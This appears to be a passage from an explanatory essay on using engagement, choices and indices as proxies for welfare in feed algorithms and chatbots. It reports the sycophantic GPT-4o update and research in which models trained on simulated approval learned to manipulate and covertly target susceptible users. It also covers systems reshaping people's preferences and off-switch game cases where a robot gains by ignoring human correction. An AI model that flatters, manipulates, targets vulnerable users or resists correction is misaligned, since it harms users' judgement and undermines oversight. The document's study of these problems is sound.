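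score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the probability that the user will engage in a particular way, and each w is a weight the company chose. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a feed's ranking algorithm gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27. A photograph of a friend's baby has a 20% chance of getting a like from a user and a 0.2% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.054, or about 0.25. An insult to her political party has a 2% chance of a like and a 1.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.405, or about 0.43. The algorithm therefore ranks the insult above the photograph. If she replies, it can use her reply as evidence that she will reply to the next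 insult.

### Meaningful social interactions

According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook's users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less in late 2017 than before. That December the company drew up a new metric for ranking posts, "meaningful social interactions", which it announced in January 2018. Facebook said the metric was meant to favour exchanges between friends and family. A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to improve people's experience and had tested several versions before the launch. The metric was also meant to reverse the fall in engagement.

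The system gave points for each kind of interaction. A like was worth one point, and from 2017 each of Facebook's emoji reactions, including "love", "haha" and "angry", was worth five, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and therefore showed a stronger emotional response (Nieman Lab, 2021). That is plausible, but the emotion can be anger, and a post with 50 "angry" reactions earned 250 points from them, more than the 200 points a post earned from 200 likes.

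Facebook's own researchers soon suspected a problem, and one employee warned in an internal document that favouring controversial posts could let in more "spam/abuse/clickbait", as Inverse reports. In 2018 Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed complained by email that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 things that almost all white people have supposedly said, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021), which reviewed internal documents quoting his email. A 2019 report found that the ranking change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that "angry" was the most common reaction on many pages.

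A publisher's complaint and a count of reactions cannot show how much of this the formula caused, since American politics was angry for other reasons too. But the complaint does show adversarial Goodhart. Comments may have been a fair sign of friendly contact while people wrote them for their own reasons. Once publishers knew that comments brought readers, they had a reason to start arguments.

Facebook eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. An angry reader could still raise a post's score by commenting on it.

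### What people click and what they say they want

To test the difference directly, Milli's team had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, and the team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences between the algorithm's selection and the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

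| Outcome | Algorithm compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

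Twitter's internal experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it was working by the company's measure. But users preferred the political tweets they would have seen without it. However, they felt happier after reading the algorithm's tweets and, across all subjects, slightly preferred its choices, so the results don't support the view that engagement ranking only exploits people.

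Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty, by what they said they wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less hostile, mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A hedonist might call the new feed an improvement, but someone who thinks knowledge is part of a good life might worry about the tweets it left out.

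The study recorded reactions to single tweets, so it cannot show lasting harm. An experiment that changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds found no significant effect on their feelings about political opponents over periods of up to three months.

In 2024, Epstein and colleagues compared the feed on X (formerly Twitter) with what users said they valued in life, such as tradition or caring for others. They surveyed 715 American users and had a language model label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15, so the algorithm tended slightly to promote what users valued less.

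The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive. The researchers suggest that people like and repost what they agree with but often reply to what they object to, and that the algorithm learns most from the replies. Their evidence is thin, because they could label only 961 acts of engagement, from 149 people, and about 7% of engagement was replies. They say the explanation still needs a causal test.

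### How a thumbs-up changes a chatbot

A feed selects from posts that other people have written, but ratings of a chatbot's answers can change what it writes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process. Engineers take a model that has already learned to produce text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

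No user has rated these new answers, so engineers usually score them with a reward model trained on old answers and the thumbs they received. Many versions of the method also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. The best that it can then do is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of writing answer y before and after training, r(y) is the answer's score, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

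Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 30% of its answers, and the reward model predicts that 60% of users would approve of a flattering answer and 50% of a plain one. If β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original chatbot's behaviour, is 0.05, training raises the share of flattering answers to 76%. If β is 0.02, the share reaches about 98%, so a mild preference for flattery leads to flattery in almost every answer. This would happen even if the reward model predicted approval accurately, and it is separate from the errors that grow when a system optimises a reward model too hard.

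Users often rate an answer before they see its consequences, which makes the rating less informative about their welfare. A man who asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant can give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up immediately. If the restaurant fails a year later, he is unlikely to change his rating.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users noticed that ChatGPT seemed to agree with them constantly, even in potentially harmful situations, according to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded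 that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying".

Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while the user-rating signal scores them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If each has half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though each signal's scores are unchanged.

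The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and those users liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

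The A/B test was a poor check for flattery, because if users' approval favours flattery during training, it will probably do so in the test as well. The testers were asking a different question, so their impressions were worth more than their small number suggests.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The public complaints were also user feedback, and they showed that users can recognise sycophancy. The users who complained were considering the chatbot's behaviour as a whole, whereas a thumbs-up applies to a single answer.

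OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and also lists more recent training data and changes to the chatbot's memory as possible causes. It gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs data, which would show how much that signal mattered. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The software developer Simon Willison called that statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the second for its detail (Willison, 2025).

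Williams and colleagues (2024) had already produced a worse version of the problem on purpose. They trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get it. When only a small minority of the simulated users were susceptible, models could learn to target them and behave normally with everyone else, which average ratings would do little to reveal. Later experiments have tested how flattery affects people, using thousands of real participants. But researchers instructed the chatbots to flatter, so these experiments don't show how often training on real users' approval produces flattery.

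### A chatbot that takes your side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

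Three experiments tested the effect on 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot disapproved, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about half a point higher and were more willing to use it again. The imagined disputes had larger effects on people's judgement of themselves, at 2.04 and 1.53 points.

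These judgements did not differ significantly with the reply's tone, warm or machine-like, or with whether people thought a human had written it. People trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a human, but it swayed them just as much when they thought it came from a machine.

A company that used the ratings as its objective would have chosen the chatbot that made people less willing to repair a relationship. It is unclear whether this left them worse off, because nobody established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, and someone who has done nothing wrong may lose little by not apologising. The experiments also compared the supportive chatbot only with a critical one, because participants tended to read neutral answers as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves.

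### Three weeks of agreement

A second team, which included Cheng and Lee, followed people for longer. Their trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 1,364 Americans. Participants either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, or had no chatbot. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. To make the neutral one, the team added a second step that removed any validating language from each answer.

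After their sessions, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better, found the conversation more helpful and felt more understood than people with the neutral one. The table compares the two groups on broader outcomes. The effect size d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Size of d |
|---|---|---|
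| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Preference for friends and family over AI for advice | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| Time spent with other people | no significant difference | 0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | no significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | no significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | no significant difference | 0.06 |

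The fall in social satisfaction fits the pattern of immediate approval followed by a worse outcome, but the effect is small. A randomly chosen person from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time. The researchers also preregistered this outcome as exploratory, so it needs replication more than their main outcomes do.

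Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a machine understands people effortlessly, they judge their friends by a higher standard. People given the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers randomized which chatbot people used, not the size of the gap, so some other difference between the groups might explain both the smaller gap and the fall in satisfaction.

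Several results are evidence against general harm. The type of chatbot made no difference to people's emotional well-being over the three weeks, and the sycophantic group did not withdraw from others. In a separate study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This result is in some tension with the earlier experiments, although they measured different outcomes, and it strengthens the suspicion that part of what Cheng and colleagues found was an effect of criticism.

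The trial also gives little evidence about whether people would be better off without a chatbot. As Ruan and colleagues point out, it had a group with no AI, but the reported comparisons are mostly between the sycophantic and neutral versions. The researchers chose topics where the user was doing something arguably unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because bad validation would matter most there, so the average effect of ordinary use could well be smaller.

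People still tend to choose a sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. In another of the team's studies, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that let users pick a chatbot's personality would therefore still supply a lot of flattery.

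### What companies say they optimise for

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. In its second account, OpenAI said its reward signals are meant to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them.

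Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it may not solve the problem. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it remembered nothing between sessions. A company that asked users about the product after three weeks would still have preferred that version, and would have discovered the harm only by asking about users' friends.

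Asking people about their lives is slow, however. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Positive AI* that well-being changes slowly while companies update their systems quickly, and that it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to one feature of a product. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2018 that well-being should be the goal of AI, they note, but that year Facebook's ranking formula was counting an angry-face reaction as five likes.

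At a workshop, 18 experts from seven major social media platforms agreed that many companies predict how users would answer survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to stay, so it may not hurt a company's business. But rankings still depend mainly on engagement, because few users answer surveys while all of them click on things, and advertising revenue depends on how long they spend on the site.

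Outsiders can check some of this. The browser extensions let researchers compare a feed with the posts available for it, without the company's help. Facebook's weights became public through leaked documents, and Twitter's through code the company released. Anyone can test how often a chatbot sides with the user, as Cheng's team did with 11 models. A chatbot's reward signals are much harder to inspect. OpenAI disclosed that it had added the thumbs data and overruled its testers, but it did not publish the signals' weights, and researchers cannot work them out from the chatbot's answers alone.

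## Choices as a measure of what people want

A feed that ranks posts by clicks assumes that people's choices show what they value. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a *revealed preference*, an idea that the American economist Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. If apples and oranges cost the same and a woman buys apples, an economist infers that she prefers apples.

Enough choices can produce an objective function. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected number. The axioms require that she can rank any two options, that her rankings never run in a circle, that her preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities, and that mixing the same chance of a third outcome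 into two options doesn't change which one she prefers.

Measuring welfare by choices appeals to engineers for the same reason as measuring it by clicks, which is that it needs no theory of happiness. A runner who enters a marathon has already decided that it is worth the pain. A desire theorist might accept the resulting function as close to welfare itself. For a hedonist it is only a proxy, and Aliman and Kester warn that people's biases can make their choices a poor guide to what they go on to experience. The rats that pressed a lever until they were exhausted also revealed a preference, which suggests that getting what one chooses does not always make one better off.

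### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse* reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. A machine that only copied the behaviour would be no better than the person it copied and might fail in a new situation. If it learns that a driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anyone, it can apply that goal to a road she has never driven on.

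People make mistakes, so most methods assume that they choose well only on average. The usual formula, which also turns people's comparisons of chatbot answers into training scores, is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the better option. Suppose she drinks tea on three mornings out of four and coffee on the fourth. The formula implies that β times the difference in utility is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Tea is therefore better by 1.1 units if β is 1, but by 11 units if she is a more careless chooser with a β of 0.1.

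Someone who prefers tea will choose it whether her preference is weak or strong, so her choices can't show how much she cares. A machine that serves only her doesn't need that information, since it should bring her tea either way, but one that adds up welfare across people must weigh her gain from tea against her neighbour's loss.

### A man who never calls his sister

A deeper problem arises when the machine has no information about how well people pursue what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a *planner*, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. The machine can observe only the behaviour. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour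 from that reward function.

Suppose a man can call his sister or watch television every evening, and he always watches television. The table lists four explanations, with invented rewards in the last row.

| How he chooses | Reward for television | Reward for calling |
|---|---|---|
| He picks the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| He picks the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| He watches television whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
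| He puts off anything that takes effort | 2 | 5 |

A man who watches television instead of making a phone call may be rational and prefer television. He may also be perfectly anti-rational and always choose what he least wants, or he may have no preferences at all. A fourth explanation, which a friend who knew him might favour, is that he wants to call but fails to do it. A machine built to help him would buy him a better television under the first explanation, take his television away under the second, and remind him to call under the fourth.

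Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must be able to reproduce the man's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three explanations add almost nothing to that description. For example, "Whatever he does earns 1, and he maximises" adds one short line of code.

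The true explanation of a person's choices probably takes far more information to describe, because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation takes more information, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

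The case against simplicity holds without the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward gives a pair that describes someone who wants the opposite of everything the man wants and completely fails to get it. This pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program is longer only by the two minus signs. So even if the true explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple, and a machine that acted on the opposite reward would do him as much harm as it could.

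### How much has to be assumed

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They hope that a few such assumptions about planners and rewards would let a machine infer the rest from data. They call these assumptions *normative* because the assumptions concern what counts as a mistake.

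A machine built to assume that people want something, and get it more often than chance would allow, can easily rule out the explanations that a person always picks the worse option or wants nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning already performs well on many well-defined tasks with assumptions of this sort, so the theorem is hardly a practical concern for a machine learning to park a car.

The remaining question is whether the man prefers television or wants to call but puts it off. This is harder to settle, and it is the one that matters for his welfare. He may say that he wishes he called more often. But saying so is also behaviour, and the machine needs a basis for giving it more weight than the evenings he spends watching television. He might mean it, or he might only think that a good brother ought to say it.

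In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a principle for such cases called *resource rationality*, which treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A machine that assumed this would give more weight to what people choose after long thought than to what they do in a hurry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the principle may avoid the theorem's difficulty, but Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice.

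A wrong assumption about which choices are irrational can also be worse than none, because the machine may act on it with great confidence. People disagree about which choices are irrational, both within and across cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. An engineer who infers welfare from choices therefore still has to take a view about what is good for people in order to decide which choices are mistakes.

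### Wanting only what is on offer

Even when people make no mistakes, what they want depends on what they can get. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster called his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, and philosophers now call such wants *adaptive preferences*. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum argued that poor and oppressed people may stop wanting things they have no hope of getting.

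A woman from a village where girls have never gone to school might decline a charity's offer of free evening classes. Measured by revealed preference, the classes have no value to her, so a system that maximised this measure would spend the money elsewhere. In the same way, a system that maximised satisfaction scores would neglect people who had learned to expect little.

She may still be right to decline, and it would be insulting to assume otherwise. Elster distinguished between people who deliberately reshape their desires and people whose desires shrink without their noticing, but a record of choices doesn't show which happened. The charity could pay her to try the classes for a month and then ask again. If she had come to love reading, though, her answer would reflect preferences the charity had changed.

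### Which Bob sets the standard?

A machine that interacts with people for years will change what they want, whether or not anyone intends it to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using small mathematical models in which the machine's actions can change the person's reward function.

In one model, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. Two showings therefore total 0, the same as doing nothing, and three total +100. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob would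 always want to see it.

If the original Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, letting him decide would keep him one, and would pull him back if he ever began to doubt. This rule can also make people miserable. In another of the models, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he dislikes the life. A system that followed his first preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, where he would score −10 a step by his new standards.

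Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | She can't outgrow her old preferences |
| That of the person she would have become without the system | The system can't help her do better than that |
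| The person's at each moment, with no influence on how she changes | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | The system may favour clickbait |
| That of one version of her, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| That of every version she could become, all of whom must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

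The models are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in them, so the results show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Real systems do resemble some of the rules, though. Recommenders that maximise long-run clicks come close to the first, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

The mathematics alone doesn't determine which influence is acceptable. Suppose the same numbers described a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Most people would want the system to arrange the lessons, even though the model is the same. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people usually do an acceptable job of helping friends and children through changes like these without a theory of whose preferences count.

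Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that a system trained to fulfil people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because that can be the simplest way to fulfil them. In their simulations, an AI system could drastically alter a person's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They want the objective to penalise loss of agency separately. This would give the system a reason not to change people's goals, but somebody would have to measure agency, and that measure would be another proxy.

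### A machine that knows it might be wrong

All these systems treat the inferred preferences as settled and maximise them. In an *assistance game*, the machine remains uncertain about the preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and learns from what the human does, so it has an incentive to observe her and she has an incentive to teach it.

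*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game to examine whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise.

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
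|---|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who always decides correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a human who errs 40% of the time | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Waiting for the human's decision is worth 6 if she knows what is good for her, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore gains from keeping its off switch, even though it cares only about her reward. If she errs 40% of the time, the robot gains nothing by letting her switch it off, and if she errs more often than that, it does better by ignoring her.

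With these payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad does better by waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. This rule is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer him an off switch. The rule is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong, because that is when the switch would be most useful.

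A flat error rate is probably too pessimistic for decisions that matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less as the stakes rise, using the same kind of formula as in the tea drinker example. With this formula, someone who errs 40% of the time when 10 units are at stake would err less than 2% of the time when 100 are. The assumption fits a careful buyer who ignores the price of milk but checks the price of a house. It is a worse fit for someone in a panic, or for a user choosing a chatbot that flatters him.

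Making the robot more uncertain doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot asks permission so often that it is barely useful.

Assistance games also share the difficulties of inferring preferences. A woman's reach towards the salt is evidence that she wants salt only if she would have reached elsewhere had she wanted pepper. Likewise, in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what the robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole pattern of behaviour. The robot therefore needs a model of how wants lead to actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't get one from observation alone. The 2016 definition also assumes that the human's wants stay fixed, so it doesn't resolve Bob's case.

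When a robot learns what several people want from their choices, some of them may mislead it. Suppose two flatmates set the heating while a robot watches, and the robot then chooses the temperature that maximises their combined welfare. One of them could exaggerate how warm she likes the flat by turning the heating up to 28 degrees. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that people who pretend have to live with the choices they make, as she would have to sit in the heat, and they explore how far this keeps people honest.

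### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to a more basic assumption, that preferences adequately represent what people value. The assumption is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and rely on "preferences" instead.

A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Two people may both prefer a quiet restaurant, one because he is hard of hearing and the other because she wants to discuss a divorce. If the only quiet table is next to her husband's colleagues, the two diners' preferences will diverge, and a machine that had recorded only their original ranking couldn't predict that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or health, and that a machine needs to learn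 these reasons and concepts.

Someone who favours the preference-based approach can answer that a utility function can account for people's reasons by taking honesty, health and quiet as inputs and giving each a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find much merit in this reply, but object that it assumes people can always trade one value against another. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a pair of experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain.

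The classic defence of complete rankings is that others can exploit anyone who lacks one. Suppose a woman can't rank staying in her country against emigrating, but would rather stay with a small grant than without it. She starts with the grant, gives it up to emigrate, then agrees to stay without it instead. Each swap seemed acceptable, but she ends up worse off than she began. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that she can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap and could still leave the two countries unranked.

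Standard reward functions also handle promises poorly, because they score each moment separately and add up the scores. Whether handing over £50 keeps a promise depends on what someone said last week. An engineer can solve this by scoring whole histories instead, but then some function will fit almost any behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a function could score that exact sequence 1 and everything else 0. This function would fit her purchases perfectly but would not help anyone decide what to buy her tomorrow.

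Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort. For an assistant that helps someone over many years, they propose replacing preference satisfaction as the target with standards for what a good assistant does. The people the assistant affects should negotiate those standards.

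The standards could forbid the assistant to manipulate Bob, so it would not have to work out which version of him to satisfy. However, this replaces the search for a welfare function with a political process, and people would bring their preferences to that too. Li, who favours moving beyond preferences, also warns that the results may depend on how well each community can organise and express its values.

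## Composite indices of flourishing

Most communities that negotiate standards for an assistant would name several things that are good for people. A composite index measures such things separately and combines them into one score. A drug that made a woman euphoric would raise her happiness, but it wouldn't mend her friendships or pay her rent, so an index that covered all three would be harder to manipulate than a happiness meter or a single survey question. Covering more things also reduces the risk that a system maximising the index will sacrifice something the index omits.

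Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index is the best-known national example. Its nine domains are psychological well-being, health, education, use of time, culture, governance, community life, ecology and living standards. Each indicator has a sufficiency cut-off, and a person gets no credit for exceeding it, so extra wealth can't make up for illness. The index covers only residents whom surveyors can reach, which excludes exiles. In the early 1990s, tens of thousands of Nepali-speaking people left Bhutan, many of them under pressure from the government. This happened before the index existed, so nobody did it to improve a score, but a system that maximised such an index could gain by driving out the people who lacked the most.

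Much recent work starts from a list by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. His surveys cover five main domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close social relationships. He chose them because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. He added financial and material stability as a means of sustaining the other five.

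### Scoring a chatbot's advice

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) turned this list into a test for language models, the Flourishing AI Benchmark, and added a seventh dimension, faith and spirituality. Most of the researchers work for Gloo, which describes itself as "a technology platform serving the faith ecosystem" (Gloo, *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*, 2025), or for Gloo's partner Valkyrie Intelligence.

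VanderWeele had treated religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like work or education, rather than as one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues cite research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, showing that people with an active church life tend to flourish more broadly. That is a weak reason for adding the dimension, because if going to church makes people happier and less lonely, the benefit already appears under happiness and relationships. A better reason is that many religious people regard communion with God as part of flourishing itself, though others would not include it at all.

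The benchmark has 1,229 questions. About 69% are factual, such as which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest ask for advice, such as whether to pay off debt or save money. Another language model, such as GPT-4o mini, judges the advice in the role of an expert in one dimension. It answers 25 yes-or-no questions about each response, and each "yes" adds or subtracts points. Being concise adds 0.25 points, referring to a principle of the dimension adds 3, and agreeing with at least half of its principles adds another 4. Promoting harmful behaviour subtracts 100.

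The benchmark then converts the points to a score from 0 to 100, with any negative total becoming 0. The conversion uses a maximum of 32.5 points, but the positive weights in the published rubric add up to only 30.25, so a perfect answer would score about 93 on those weights. Hilliard and colleagues treat a score of 90 as showing strong alignment, a cutoff they call "somewhat arbitrary".

Judges for the other dimensions also score a piece of advice if they consider it relevant to theirs. An answer about retirement savings that suggests talking to one's family can therefore earn a "tangential" score for relationships. This rewards a chatbot for considering the whole person, but the judges decide relevance from the answer alone, so a chatbot that recommends endless overtime without mentioning health loses no points for health. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish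 a complete answer from an incomplete one in such cases.

Twenty-eight models were tested once each. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, the smallest model came last with 44, and the average was 60. The table gives the average scores by dimension.

| Dimension | Factual questions | Advice | Tangential | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 90 | 79 | 77 | 81 |
| Health | 60 | 86 | 76 | 72 |
| Relationships | 51 | 83 | 73 | 67 |
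| Happiness | 88 | 54 | 58 | 65 |
| Character | 32 | 87 | 84 | 58 |
| Meaning | 49 | 58 | 62 | 56 |
| Faith | 53 | 39 | 21 | 35 |

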